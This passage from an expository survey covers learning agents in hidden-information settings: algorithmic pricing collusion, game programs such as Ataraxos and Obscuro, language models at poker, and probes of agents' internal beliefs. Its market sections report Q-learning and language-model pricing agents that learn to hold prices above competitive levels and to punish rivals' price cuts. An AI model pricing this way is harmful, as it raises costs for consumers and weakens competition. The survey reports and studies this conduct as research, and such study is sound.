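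The researchers also removed or altered parts of the environment, including the rewards, the bartering actions and the agents' ability to eat what they could trade. Some of these changes helped trade to emerge and others prevented it. The experiments therefore show that learning agents can create informative prices under suitable rules, but not that they will do so wherever trade would benefit them.

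### Sellers who see each other's prices

With only a few sellers, each can affect the others' profits and may learn to respond to what they do. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two sellers of similar products. Each seller could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Before choosing, it saw both sellers' prices from the previous period, but it did not know how demand worked.

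The sellers used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 actions, the table has 3,375 entries. After choosing price a in situation s, the seller updates one of them:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, here 0.15, sets how far the new result moves the old estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, s′. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimated value. In the main experiment, they still chose at random 1% of the time after about 1.15 million periods.

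Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit in the competitive equilibrium of a single period and 100% is the profit sellers would make acting as one monopolist. Profits averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, and the average stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

To see why the sellers didn't undercut each other, the researchers waited until learning had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The goods cost 1 to make, and the competitive price was about 1.47. When both sellers had settled on 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price about 13%, to around 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable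 in more than 95% of cases, typically lowering that seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

After a seller was forced to cut its price slightly, it lowered the price again in the next period, as if it expected to be punished. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point would not normally do this.

When sellers could not see past prices, they had no way to punish a price cut and learned to price almost competitively. Sellers that could see past prices but gave little weight to future profits also came close to the competitive outcome. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the profit measure fell to 16%, and the gaps between the 15 available prices could alone account for about 12%.

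These results are strong evidence about the simulated market, because the researchers controlled everything the sellers saw and could test how the sellers would act in any situation. They are weaker evidence about real markets. At one typical setting, learning took 850,000 periods, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, or about ten days for a program that changes them every second. However, prices began to rise much earlier, and firms can train software in simulation before using it.

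### Sellers who see only the market price

In many markets, sellers can't observe what their rivals do. The economists Green and Porter published the classic theory of collusion under these conditions in 1984. Each firm in their model sees the market price, which falls if a rival produces too much but also if demand happens to be weak. Firms can still collude to restrict output if they respond to any sufficiently low price with a temporary price war.

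*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) has Q-learning sellers play a version of this game. The price is d minus the two sellers' total output, where d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Suppose a seller produces 85 units and sees a price of 120. Its rival may have produced 85 when demand was low or 105 when demand was high, so the seller can't tell whether the rival overproduced.

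The researchers compared sellers who saw both past outputs with sellers who saw only the last price, under both steady and random demand. The table gives profits on the same scale as before.

| What sellers see | Steady demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' last outputs | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| Only the last price | 89.60% | 76.25% |

With steady demand, sellers made higher profits when they saw less. They lost no information, because a seller that knows its own output can work out its rival's from the price when demand is steady. Their tables were also much smaller, with 555 entries instead of 3,375, so they tried each entry more often and may have found it easier to coordinate. As with sight range in the StarCraft battles, seeing less can make learning easier.

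This complicates the comparison for random demand. Calzolari and colleagues therefore compared how much random demand lowered profits in each row. The drop was about 13 points when sellers saw only the price and about 4 when they saw both outputs. They attribute the 9-point difference to sellers being unable to identify cheating. The calculation assumes the smaller table helps equally with and without random demand, which may not be true. With larger demand shocks, the same calculation gives about 18 points, but sellers who saw only the price still reached 72%.

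The sellers' punishments resembled those in Green and Porter's theory, except that these sellers remembered only the last price. Firms in the theory remember when a price war began, so they know when to end it. On average, the sellers learned to produce more when the last price was lower, but not enough to keep the price that low. The price therefore recovered a little in the next period, the sellers then produced a little less, and the price war gradually faded.

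Weak demand also set off price wars, even when nobody had cheated. Sellers who can't see each other's output can't easily avoid this, because if they ignored low prices, a rival could produce too much and blame weak demand.

The sellers' strategies also depended on the partner they had trained with. When sellers faced strangers after training, the profit measure dropped from 75% to about 40%. It passed 60% again after a few thousand periods as the new partners adapted.

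The experiment suggests that regulators could reduce this kind of collusion somewhat by hiding rivals' prices or outputs from sellers, but that this would not restore competition, at least if sellers can still see a market price that depends on what everyone does.

### Strategy or poor learning

Sellers can also end up charging high prices because they failed to find a better option. Calvano and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning sellers restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. These sellers couldn't punish anyone or be deterred by punishment, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable output.

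Pricing software can make a similar mistake if it ignores competitors when it estimates demand. Suppose two shops tend to raise their prices at the same time. Neither loses many customers, because the other is more expensive too. Software that uses only its own shop's records may estimate that customers hardly respond to price, and recommend raising it again. This error pushes prices up, whereas the two sellers who treated the price as fixed ended up producing too much.

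The forced price cuts are good evidence that poor learning was not the main cause in Calvano and colleagues' market. The researchers also checked how well each seller responded to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, neither seller could have done better in the situations that arose, and the average loss over all sessions was only 0.2%. The sellers responded less well in situations they rarely met, but their average loss there was still below 2%.

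A later exchange concerned how pricing algorithms explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2021) studied algorithms that learn only from the price they have just charged, without working out what other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the method of exploration is what matters. They maintain that algorithms that try prices at random learn to punish price cuts, whereas those in the other study explored mechanically. If so, the same high price can have different causes depending on how the algorithms explored during training, and researchers have to examine the algorithms' strategies to identify the cause.

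*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which both causes appear. Several speculators know what an asset is worth but not how much other people will buy or sell for unrelated reasons (*noise trading*). If the speculators trade heavily on good news, the price rises and their advantage shrinks. They would earn more if they all traded cautiously, but each is tempted to trade more than the others. The speculators use Q-learning, and the only history they see is the previous period's price and asset value.

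When there was little noise trading and prices did not follow the asset's value closely, the speculators learned a strategy like Green and Porter's. They traded cautiously until the price moved too far from its usual level, then traded aggressively for a while. When there was more noise trading, or prices followed value more closely, they did not learn this strategy, and Dou and colleagues proved that even fully rational traders could not sustain it under those conditions. The speculators still earned more than they would have under competition.

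The reason was a bias in how the speculators learned. Suppose, for illustration, that an aggressive strategy is equally likely to gain 14 or lose 10, for an average of 2, while a cautious one always earns 1. A speculator that has correctly valued the aggressive strategy at 2 then suffers a loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate falls to 0.9 · 2 − 0.1 · 10 = 0.8, so it switches to the cautious strategy and stops collecting the results that would correct the estimate. After a lucky gain, the estimate is too high, but the speculator keeps using the strategy and later results bring the estimate back down. Over time, speculators tend to abandon aggressive strategies, and because they all do so, they all profit.

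Researchers can tell the two mechanisms apart because they respond differently to changes in the market. With less noise trading, profits from the threat of punishment rise, while profits from the learning bias fall. When speculators care more about the future, profits from the threat rise and profits from the bias hardly change. Both mechanisms make the price less informative about the asset for people who rely on it. All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps to sustain the high profits but isn't strictly necessary.

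Whether all of this is collusion depends partly on the definition. The opinion piece *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues describe behaviour without agreement, communication or intent. Calvano and colleagues require a system of rewards and punishments but no agreement, so their definition would exclude the profits from biased learning. The distinction matters for the remedy because a better learning algorithm might remove the bias, but it could also make sellers better at punishing each other.

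### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Simulations show that learning algorithms can raise prices, but not how often they do so in real markets. The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied petrol stations. Calzolari and colleagues report that the stations that adopted pricing algorithms had considerably higher profit margins afterwards.

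Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby, and in markets with two stations, only when both had adopted the software. This pattern fits weaker competition better than improved demand forecasting, which would help even a station with no competitors.

The evidence from stations does not show how competition became weaker. Outside researchers can't force a station to cut its price and watch its rival respond, or read the strategy from the software, as Calvano and colleagues could. Punishment, biased learning or software that ignores competitors could each produce higher margins. Stations also choose whether to adopt the software, so those that do may differ from the rest in other ways.

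### Markets of language-model agents

Q-learning sellers start with no knowledge of business and need a very long time to learn, whereas a large language model has already learned a good deal about pricing from its training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such models set prices for competing sellers, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Further tests suggested that the models kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions changed the prices a lot, so results from a single set of instructions may not generalize well.

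A buyer of services may also be unable to see what it is buying. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) model this problem, without running an experiment, in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets*. In their model, a client hires an AI agent but sees neither its ability nor its effort, so the client can base payment only on the result, which also depends on luck. Later clients can use the agent's past results to estimate its ability. Zhang and colleagues point out that common contracts can reward the wrong thing, since an agent paid by the amount of text it produces gains by writing longer answers.

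Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which some language models shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The best models of the time came close to the ideal outcome when the search system showed them the right businesses, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. The shopping agents could have compared later offers too, so hidden information did not cause this bias.

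## Matches against people: strong play with large amounts of hidden information

When a game is too large to solve, researchers usually test a program against strong opponents. Programs first beat top players at a major hidden-information game in Texas hold'em, where little information is hidden. DeepStack and Libratus played the two-player game, and in 2019 Pluribus played with more than two players. That year AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, where players see only the area around their own units. It used learning without search, and trained against a league of other agents, some of which specialised in finding its weaknesses. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, also used no search. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on the website Gravon, winning 42 of the 50 games that counted. Sokota and colleagues point out that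 most players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

Three newer programs have beaten the best human players at games with much more hidden information than poker. They differ in how they use the rules:

| | Ataraxos | Obscuro | Generals.io agent |
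|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | Stratego | Fog of War chess | Generals.io |
| **Use of the rules in training** | To generate games and supply the true hidden pieces | None, because it has no training | To generate games |
| **Use of the rules during play** | To play ahead from guessed positions | To list the possible positions and search from some of them | No search |
| **Record against a top human** | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | 16 wins, 4 losses | 189 wins, 67 losses |

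### Ataraxos: guessing the pieces and playing ahead

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a 10×10 board. Players can see where the opposing pieces are, but a piece's type stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked. A player usually wins by capturing the opponent's flag. Poker programs store a probability for each possible hand, but Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, too many for a program to do the same.

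Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built, works in five steps:

1. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. Both learn by self-play, using regularised learning to prevent cycling. This took 163 million games.
2. After self-play, a *belief network* learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces from what one player can see. The simulator supplies the correct answers. The network predicts the pieces one at a time and takes its earlier predictions into account, so that each guess makes sense as a whole.
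3. Before each move in a real game, the belief network generates a sample of possible arrangements.
4. For each candidate move, the program plays ahead from these arrangements, up to 40 moves deep, with the move network choosing for both sides. It then averages the network's predictions of who will win.
5. The program treats these averages as if they were new training results and makes one more learning update, which applies only to the current decision. It then draws its move from the updated probabilities.

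This search avoids strategy fusion because, while playing ahead, the move network still chooses each side's moves from what that side can see.

In tests against other versions of the program, search raised Ataraxos's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, a difference that corresponds to scoring about 67%. When the researchers replaced the belief network with beliefs suited to an opponent who plays at random, the rating fell to 2148. Removing the limit on how far the search's final update can move from the trained policy lowered the rating to 1733, far below the version with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploited quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

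The belief network has a similar weakness. It learned from games Ataraxos played against itself, so it guesses an opponent's pieces as if the opponent played like Ataraxos. A person may arrange and move the pieces quite differently. To make the guesses more robust, the researchers used dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

Ataraxos scored 85%, counting draws as half a win, in 20 games played over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

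Two series of Barrage, a smaller variant of Stratego with eight pieces per player, give some evidence of how much search helps against people. Without search, Ataraxos won 26 games against Niemeijer, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, even though he already knew its style from the first series. The same approach set new records in Hanabi and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

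### Obscuro: listing the positions and searching a few

In Fog of War chess, players see their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check, and a player wins by capturing the king. The number of positions a player can't rule out may rise from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves.

Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm developed, does all its work during the game. On each turn it goes through these steps:

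1. It updates a list of every position that fits what it has seen so far. It can do this from the rules alone, by trying all the opponent's possible moves and discarding results that contradict its new view. The list averaged about 17,000 positions in test games and usually stays below a million.
2. It draws up to a few hundred of these positions at random and combines them with the game tree it built on its previous turn.
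3. It computes an approximate equilibrium for this tree with a version of CFR. At the same time, it extends the tree, mostly along lines that at least one player would choose.
4. It scores each new position with Stockfish 14, a program for ordinary chess, as if both players could see the whole board.
5. When its time runs out, it plays the most likely move or picks at random among the top two or three.

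Obscuro relies on Stockfish's position scores, which come from a neural network that others trained for ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm tested a version that scored positions only by the pieces left and the number of visible squares. The full program scored 82% against this version, which still scored 55% against the previous best Fog of War program. Search therefore accounts for a good part of Obscuro's strength, but Stockfish's scores matter too.

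The common-knowledge set is far too large for Obscuro to search. Zhang and Sandholm's estimate of 10¹⁸ positions comes from games in which all the pawns block each other. Each player can then arrange their other eight pieces on the three rows nearest them in about 2 billion ways. Neither player can see the other's arrangement, so the set contains about (2 × 10⁹)² = 4 × 10¹⁸ positions.

Obscuro keeps a position in its search tree only if Obscuro can't rule it out or the opponent might not be able to. It drops positions that matter only through longer chains of reasoning, such as what the opponent believes Obscuro can't rule out.

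A simplified version of this method goes wrong even in Kuhn poker. Suppose Player 1 has the queen. Player 2 must have the jack or the king, so the possible deals are QJ and QK, with Player 1's card written first. If Player 2 has the jack, they can't rule out KJ, and if they have the king, they can't rule out JK. The method keeps these four deals and drops KQ and JQ, because both players know Player 2 doesn't have the queen.

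In the reduced game, when Player 1 holds the king, Player 2 always holds the jack and folds to any bet. Player 1 therefore does better to check the king and hope that Player 2 bluffs. Because Player 1 may have checked a king, bluffing after a check is risky, so Player 1 has to call with the queen only one time in three.

When Player 1 has the king, the method keeps a different set of deals, and its solution is always to bet. Player 1 then never checks with a king, so Player 2 can bluff more safely after a check. Using the method's solution for each card, Player 1 loses an average of 1/6 of a dollar per hand against the best reply, three times the equilibrium loss of 1/18. If Player 1 always bets the king, they should call with the queen two times in three, but the reduced game for the queen leaves out the deal that makes betting the king worthwhile.

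Zhang and Sandholm report that their method has no general guarantee but often works well in practice. It also lets Obscuro bluff. In one game, Obscuro captured with an undefended bishop, and the opponent couldn't safely recapture without knowing where Obscuro's queen was.

Obscuro ran on an ordinary desktop computer for its games against people. It won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying strength. In 2024 it won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player on chess.com, the most popular site for the game.

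### Generals.io: plain self-play without search

Generals.io is an online strategy game on a grid of up to 23×23 cells. Each player tries to capture the other's base, called a general. Players see the cells they own and the cells next to those. A public scoreboard also shows each side's total land and army, an aggregate signal like the prices in the market experiments. If the opponent's army grows while its land doesn't, the opponent may be saving up for an attack.

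*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) uses PPO to train an agent for two-player Generals.io. The agent uses no search or separate belief network. Its input includes the cells it can see, facts it recorded earlier, such as the location of the enemy general, and the scoreboard totals for the last 512 turns.

During training, the agent always played against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. An untrained agent almost never finds the enemy general on a full-size map, so it would have nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore placed the two generals close together at first and moved them further apart as the agent improved. They also added an entropy bonus. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

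The agent that played in public used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. This average usually beat the latest version of the network. Averaging parameters evidently can work for successive versions of the same network, though it doesn't work for networks in general. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains skills against opponents that the latest version no longer meets in self-play.

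Straka and colleagues ran the agent on the game's public ladder for two months. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. It won about 70% of its games against opponents rated 100 or higher, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. They also recalculated everyone's ratings from nearly 174,000 ranked games, using six versions of two rating systems. The agent came first in all six, although under one version there was a 25% chance that some other player was at least as good.

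Not every real-time game with hidden information therefore requires a league like AlphaStar's for strong play. But Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so AlphaStar may still have needed its league.

### What the simulator supplies

All three programs depend on an exact implementation of the rules, and the two that learn also need it to be fast. The Ataraxos simulator carries out millions of moves per second and can restart a game from any position, which the search needs when it plays ahead from a guess about the hidden pieces. The simulator also holds the true type of every hidden piece. The belief network learns from these types in training, but Ataraxos can't see them in a match.

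Obscuro also needs exact rules, but because it keeps a complete list of possible positions. If its program left out a legal move, the true position could disappear from the list, and everything it computed afterwards would start from false possibilities. Keeping a complete list is practical in Fog of War chess because players tend to look for information, which keeps the list short, but it would be infeasible in Stratego.

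The Generals.io agent uses its simulator only to generate experience. On one graphics processor, the simulator runs more than 40 million turns per second across many games at once. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in the simulator, and its board matched the real one in every cell on every turn. Without that accuracy, the agent could learn to rely on something that doesn't work in the real game.

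Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to be useful for decision problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators. Building the simulator may be the hardest part for a negotiation or a real financial market, since it would also have to sample hidden facts about as often as they occur in reality.

### The limits of match results

Beating strong players doesn't show that a policy is hard to exploit, because a worst-case opponent might find a weakness that no person has noticed. Sokota and colleagues gave Niemeijer a fair chance to find one by telling him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, leaving time between games for him to prepare, and paying him a $1,000 fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. But he had only 20 games. Obscuro's top opponent also had 20, over two days, with one night to study the first ten. The strongest Generals.io player had 256 games,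 which makes an easily exploitable weakness less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Short matches also leave the size of the advantage uncertain. Obscuro won 16 of its 20 games against the top player, which is consistent with a true winning rate from about 56% to 94% if the games were independent. The time limits may have favoured the programs too. Generals.io players have half a second per turn, and each side in the Fog of War match had three minutes plus two seconds per move.

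A near-perfect opponent can also miss weaknesses because it may not punish mistakes in how often a player chooses an action. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, distinguish between choosing an action that is never right in equilibrium and choosing a correct action too often or too rarely. An opponent with a fixed equilibrium policy punishes only the first mistake. In Kuhn poker, for example, a Player 1 who bluffs with every jack loses no more against Player 2's equilibrium policy than one who never bluffs. An opponent who noticed the constant bluffing could call with every queen and win more.

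### Language models at poker

Provost and colleagues used a near-equilibrium poker program, GTO Wizard AI, to test general language models in March 2026. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, with a written description of the game and no calculator or search program. The researchers adjusted the scores to remove much of the effect of luck. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Always folding lost about 65, and GPT-4, an older model, lost 136. Strong professionals typically win about 5 against their usual opponents.

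Some of the losses came from misreading visible cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as matching. The models also randomised too little. Before the shared cards came out, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what it had. Sound bluffing requires players to consider what they would do with other hands, but the models seemed to look only for the best action with the hand they held.

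*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives language models a library of advice from expert players. A conventional program identifies the situation, selects the relevant advice and narrows the choice of actions, and the language model then chooses among them. The table shows big blinds lost per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI. Slumbot, used for comparison, is an older specialised poker program.

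| Player | Unaided | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 | 8.0 |
| Slumbot | 19.4 | – |

The library cut the losses by about half or more, though the result for Opus 4.7 is uncertain by about 6 big blinds either way. Li and colleagues emphasise that all three assisted models did better than Slumbot, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 already lost less than Slumbot without help. The system doesn't run an equilibrium solver during play, but its advice already contains part of what a solver would compute, because the people who built it had studied solver results and the library includes tables of how often to play each starting hand.

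The remaining errors may occur because models don't act on what they appear to know, which *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* calls a "knowing–doing" gap. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measured a similar gap in three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, on five small games that included Kuhn poker and 2×2 Dark Hex. At each decision, the model chose an action and, in a separate request, gave probabilities for the opponent's hidden state. On average, it would have had to move 25% to 29% of the probability to other states to match the correct equilibrium belief. Its action was a best response to its stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for a random choice. Kingston and colleagues point out that the model may have acted on a different belief from the one it stated, so the mismatch doesn't prove that it reasoned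 badly from what it believed.

Rankings among the larger models are less clear. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven frontier models played 50 tournaments against each other, and four models led on at least one of nine measures. Giving the models a lasting memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. The tournaments covered only 1,000 hands, a small sample for a game with so much luck.

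Language models can also assist a solver rather than play the game. In *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), a model read the rules, used its general knowledge of strategy to propose features that make hands strategically similar, and scored each hand on them. A conventional solver then grouped the hands and computed an equilibrium for the smaller game, handling the probability calculations that language models tend to get wrong. On two poker endgames, this reduced exploitability by up to 62% compared with grouping hands by their expected strength.

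The match results against GTO Wizard AI are from March and May 2026. Scores had been improving quickly from one model to the next, so newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may play considerably better.

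## Inspecting trained agents: what they have inferred and whether people can read it

A match score measures how well an agent plays, but not what it has inferred about the cards or pieces it can't see. Researchers study those inferences by examining the numbers inside trained networks, or by designing agents whose estimates people can read directly. Hidden state makes this work harder, while complete rules make it easier.

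### Why single actions are hard to explain

In the T-Maze, a standard memory test, an agent starts in a corridor and sees a sign that shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end. By the time it reaches the junction, it can no longer see the sign. The junction looks the same in every episode, but a trained agent turns up in some and down in others because of what it holds in memory.

Many tools for explaining agents highlight the parts of the current observation that most influenced an action. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) points out that these tools usually cover one step at a time and are poor at capturing long-term patterns. In the T-Maze, they would not highlight the sign, because it is no longer in view when the agent chooses which way to turn.

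Randomized play also makes an agent's individual decisions hard to explain. In Kuhn poker, Player 2's equilibrium policy calls a bet with the queen one time in three, and nothing about a particular hand explains why Player 2 called that time. There is a reason for the frequency, but an observer would need to watch roughly 30 such decisions just to tell a player who calls a third of the time from one who calls half the time.

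An observer who sees everything can also judge an agent unfairly. When Player 2 holds a queen and faces a bet, it can't see that its opponent has a king, and against an equilibrium opponent who bluffs, calling does as well as folding on average. Someone who sees both cards may still think the call is a blunder.

### Checking an estimate against the correct belief

When the rules are complete, researchers can compare an agent's internal estimate with the right answer. The simulator holds the true state, and in small games a program can also compute the correct belief, as with the 3/4 chance of a king in Kuhn poker. For a single agent that takes action a and then receives observation o, the belief b changes to

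b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum predicts the next state using the transition rule T, and the observation rule Z then gives more weight to states that fit what the agent saw. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. With several agents, the calculation also needs the other agents' policies, which researchers can read from the trained networks once learning has stopped.

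A *probe* is a small separate model that predicts a quantity, such as a belief, from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally. To build one, researchers run the trained network on many sequences, record its activations x, and compute the correct belief b for each sequence. Without changing the network, they then fit a matrix W and a vector c so that Wx + c is as close to b as possible, and test the fit on sequences they held back. This probe is linear, so it can only add up weighted activations. If it predicts b well on the held-back sequences, the activations already contained the information in a simple form.

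In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used linear probes on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers learned to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with hidden states. The paper gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a digit that is randomly 0 or 1. An observer who joins partway through should give even odds for the next digit after seeing either "10" or "01". But if that digit is 0, an observer who saw "10" can be sure that a 1 follows, while one who saw "01" can be sure that another 0 does. A network that kept only its prediction for the next digit could not distinguish these two cases.

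In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states and the probe read 64 activations. Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the data, and it did about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences as a control, the probe did no better than giving the average answer every time. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the beliefs that the probe recovered matched those between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched those between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. For this process, the probe succeeded only when it read all the network's layers together, so a researcher who checked one layer at a time could have concluded that the belief wasn't there.

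These transformers predicted sequences but took no actions. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents used recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers from step to step as memory. The study measured *mutual information*, the number of bits of information the memory contains about the correct belief, regardless of how that information is stored. A T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 has 102 possible situations before the end, so the memory could contain at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

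In that maze, an agent that remembers everything is never uncertain about where it is. Lambrechts and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, and the best policies there had at least 4.5 bits. When they added variables that did not affect the reward, the memory lost information about them during training and gained information about the useful ones. A probe may therefore fail to find a fact because the agent had no use for it.

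Evidence from card games is less clear. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on more than two million computer-generated poker hands. A linear probe identified the category of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe about 98%. But the category depends only on cards in the record, and a nonlinear probe can do part of the calculation itself. The chance of winning is a better test because it depends on unseen cards. The probe's estimates of that chance had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, so they explained about 35% of the variation.

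### Estimates of other agents

An agent may also need to estimate what its partner can do. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup. Partners differed in how fast they did each task, and the agent could tell its partner which task to do. Its training did not reward it for estimating those speeds.

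Linear probes estimated the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, they did no better than a probe trained on random numbers, as expected before the agent has seen its partner work. Their accuracy then rose, though much less for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but couldn't assign tasks. The probes were even less accurate for these agents than for agents that had trained with only one partner. As with the irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, the agents kept the information mainly when they could act on it.

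Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which saw only their own square and what they were holding. When paired with new partners of varying competence, blind agents that had memory and had trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with one partner averaged 5.8, and those without memory averaged 1.08. Memory and varied training partners therefore helped, but the scores don't show what the memory contained.

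### Changing the estimate and watching the result

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose a poker network stores the fact that its opponent has bet. A probe could learn to turn that fact into a 3/4 chance of a king, even if the network's policy depended only on its own card. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their transformers used the beliefs.

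A direct test is to change the estimate and see whether the output changes as it should. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, did this with transformers that predicted the joint behaviour of two simple interacting agents. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each agent's hidden state almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence and left the rest unchanged. This moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief, and blending the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. This is strong evidence that the transformers used these estimates, although the method didn't work for every process the researchers tried.

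Keeping a separate belief about each agent also saves space. In one set of experiments, agents passed messages around a ring, and it took 8 numbers to describe what an observer should believe about each agent. Separate beliefs about five agents therefore take 40 numbers, while a general joint distribution over all five takes 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048. The trained transformers' activations closely matched the compact form.

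This separation can fail when the observer sees less. If the observer sees both agents' actions, it can track each agent from the messages that agent received and sent. If one agent's messages are hidden, a strange reply from the other could mean that the replying agent is in an unusual state or received an unusual message. The two uncertainties are then linked, and separate estimates miss that link. In the process Ehrlich and colleagues tested, the correct belief needed 8 numbers when everything was visible and about 22 when part of it was hidden. The number of components needed to describe 95% of the variation in the transformers' activations rose from 16 to 27 on average. An agent that sees only a small part of a map often misses other agents' actions, so its estimates may likewise be harder to separate and read.

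### What language models believe about other players

Language models can write down their beliefs, which makes them easier to inspect, but the written beliefs may not drive their actions. *TriEx* (2026) tested this at poker tables that included opponents with fixed strategies, so the researchers knew which opponents were more aggressive. The models soon ranked these opponents consistently by aggressiveness, and altering the models' beliefs about opponents in controlled ways changed the models' decisions.

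Kingston and colleagues, by contrast, found that smaller models' actions in card and board games often didn't fit their stated beliefs about the hidden state. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can act on a belief without choosing the best response to it, and a general trait such as aggressiveness is easier to infer than a particular hidden card.

In hidden-role games, players try to work out who is secretly on the other side. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) warns that the result of a game may not show how good a player's decisions were. A player can identify a traitor and still lose because the others vote the wrong way.

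Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, built an agent for the hidden-role game Avalon. A probabilistic model estimates which side each player is on, and a separate language model handles the conversation. People can read the estimates as probabilities without using a probe. In a controlled study, the agent won 67% of its games against people, and participants rated it more highly than human teammates.

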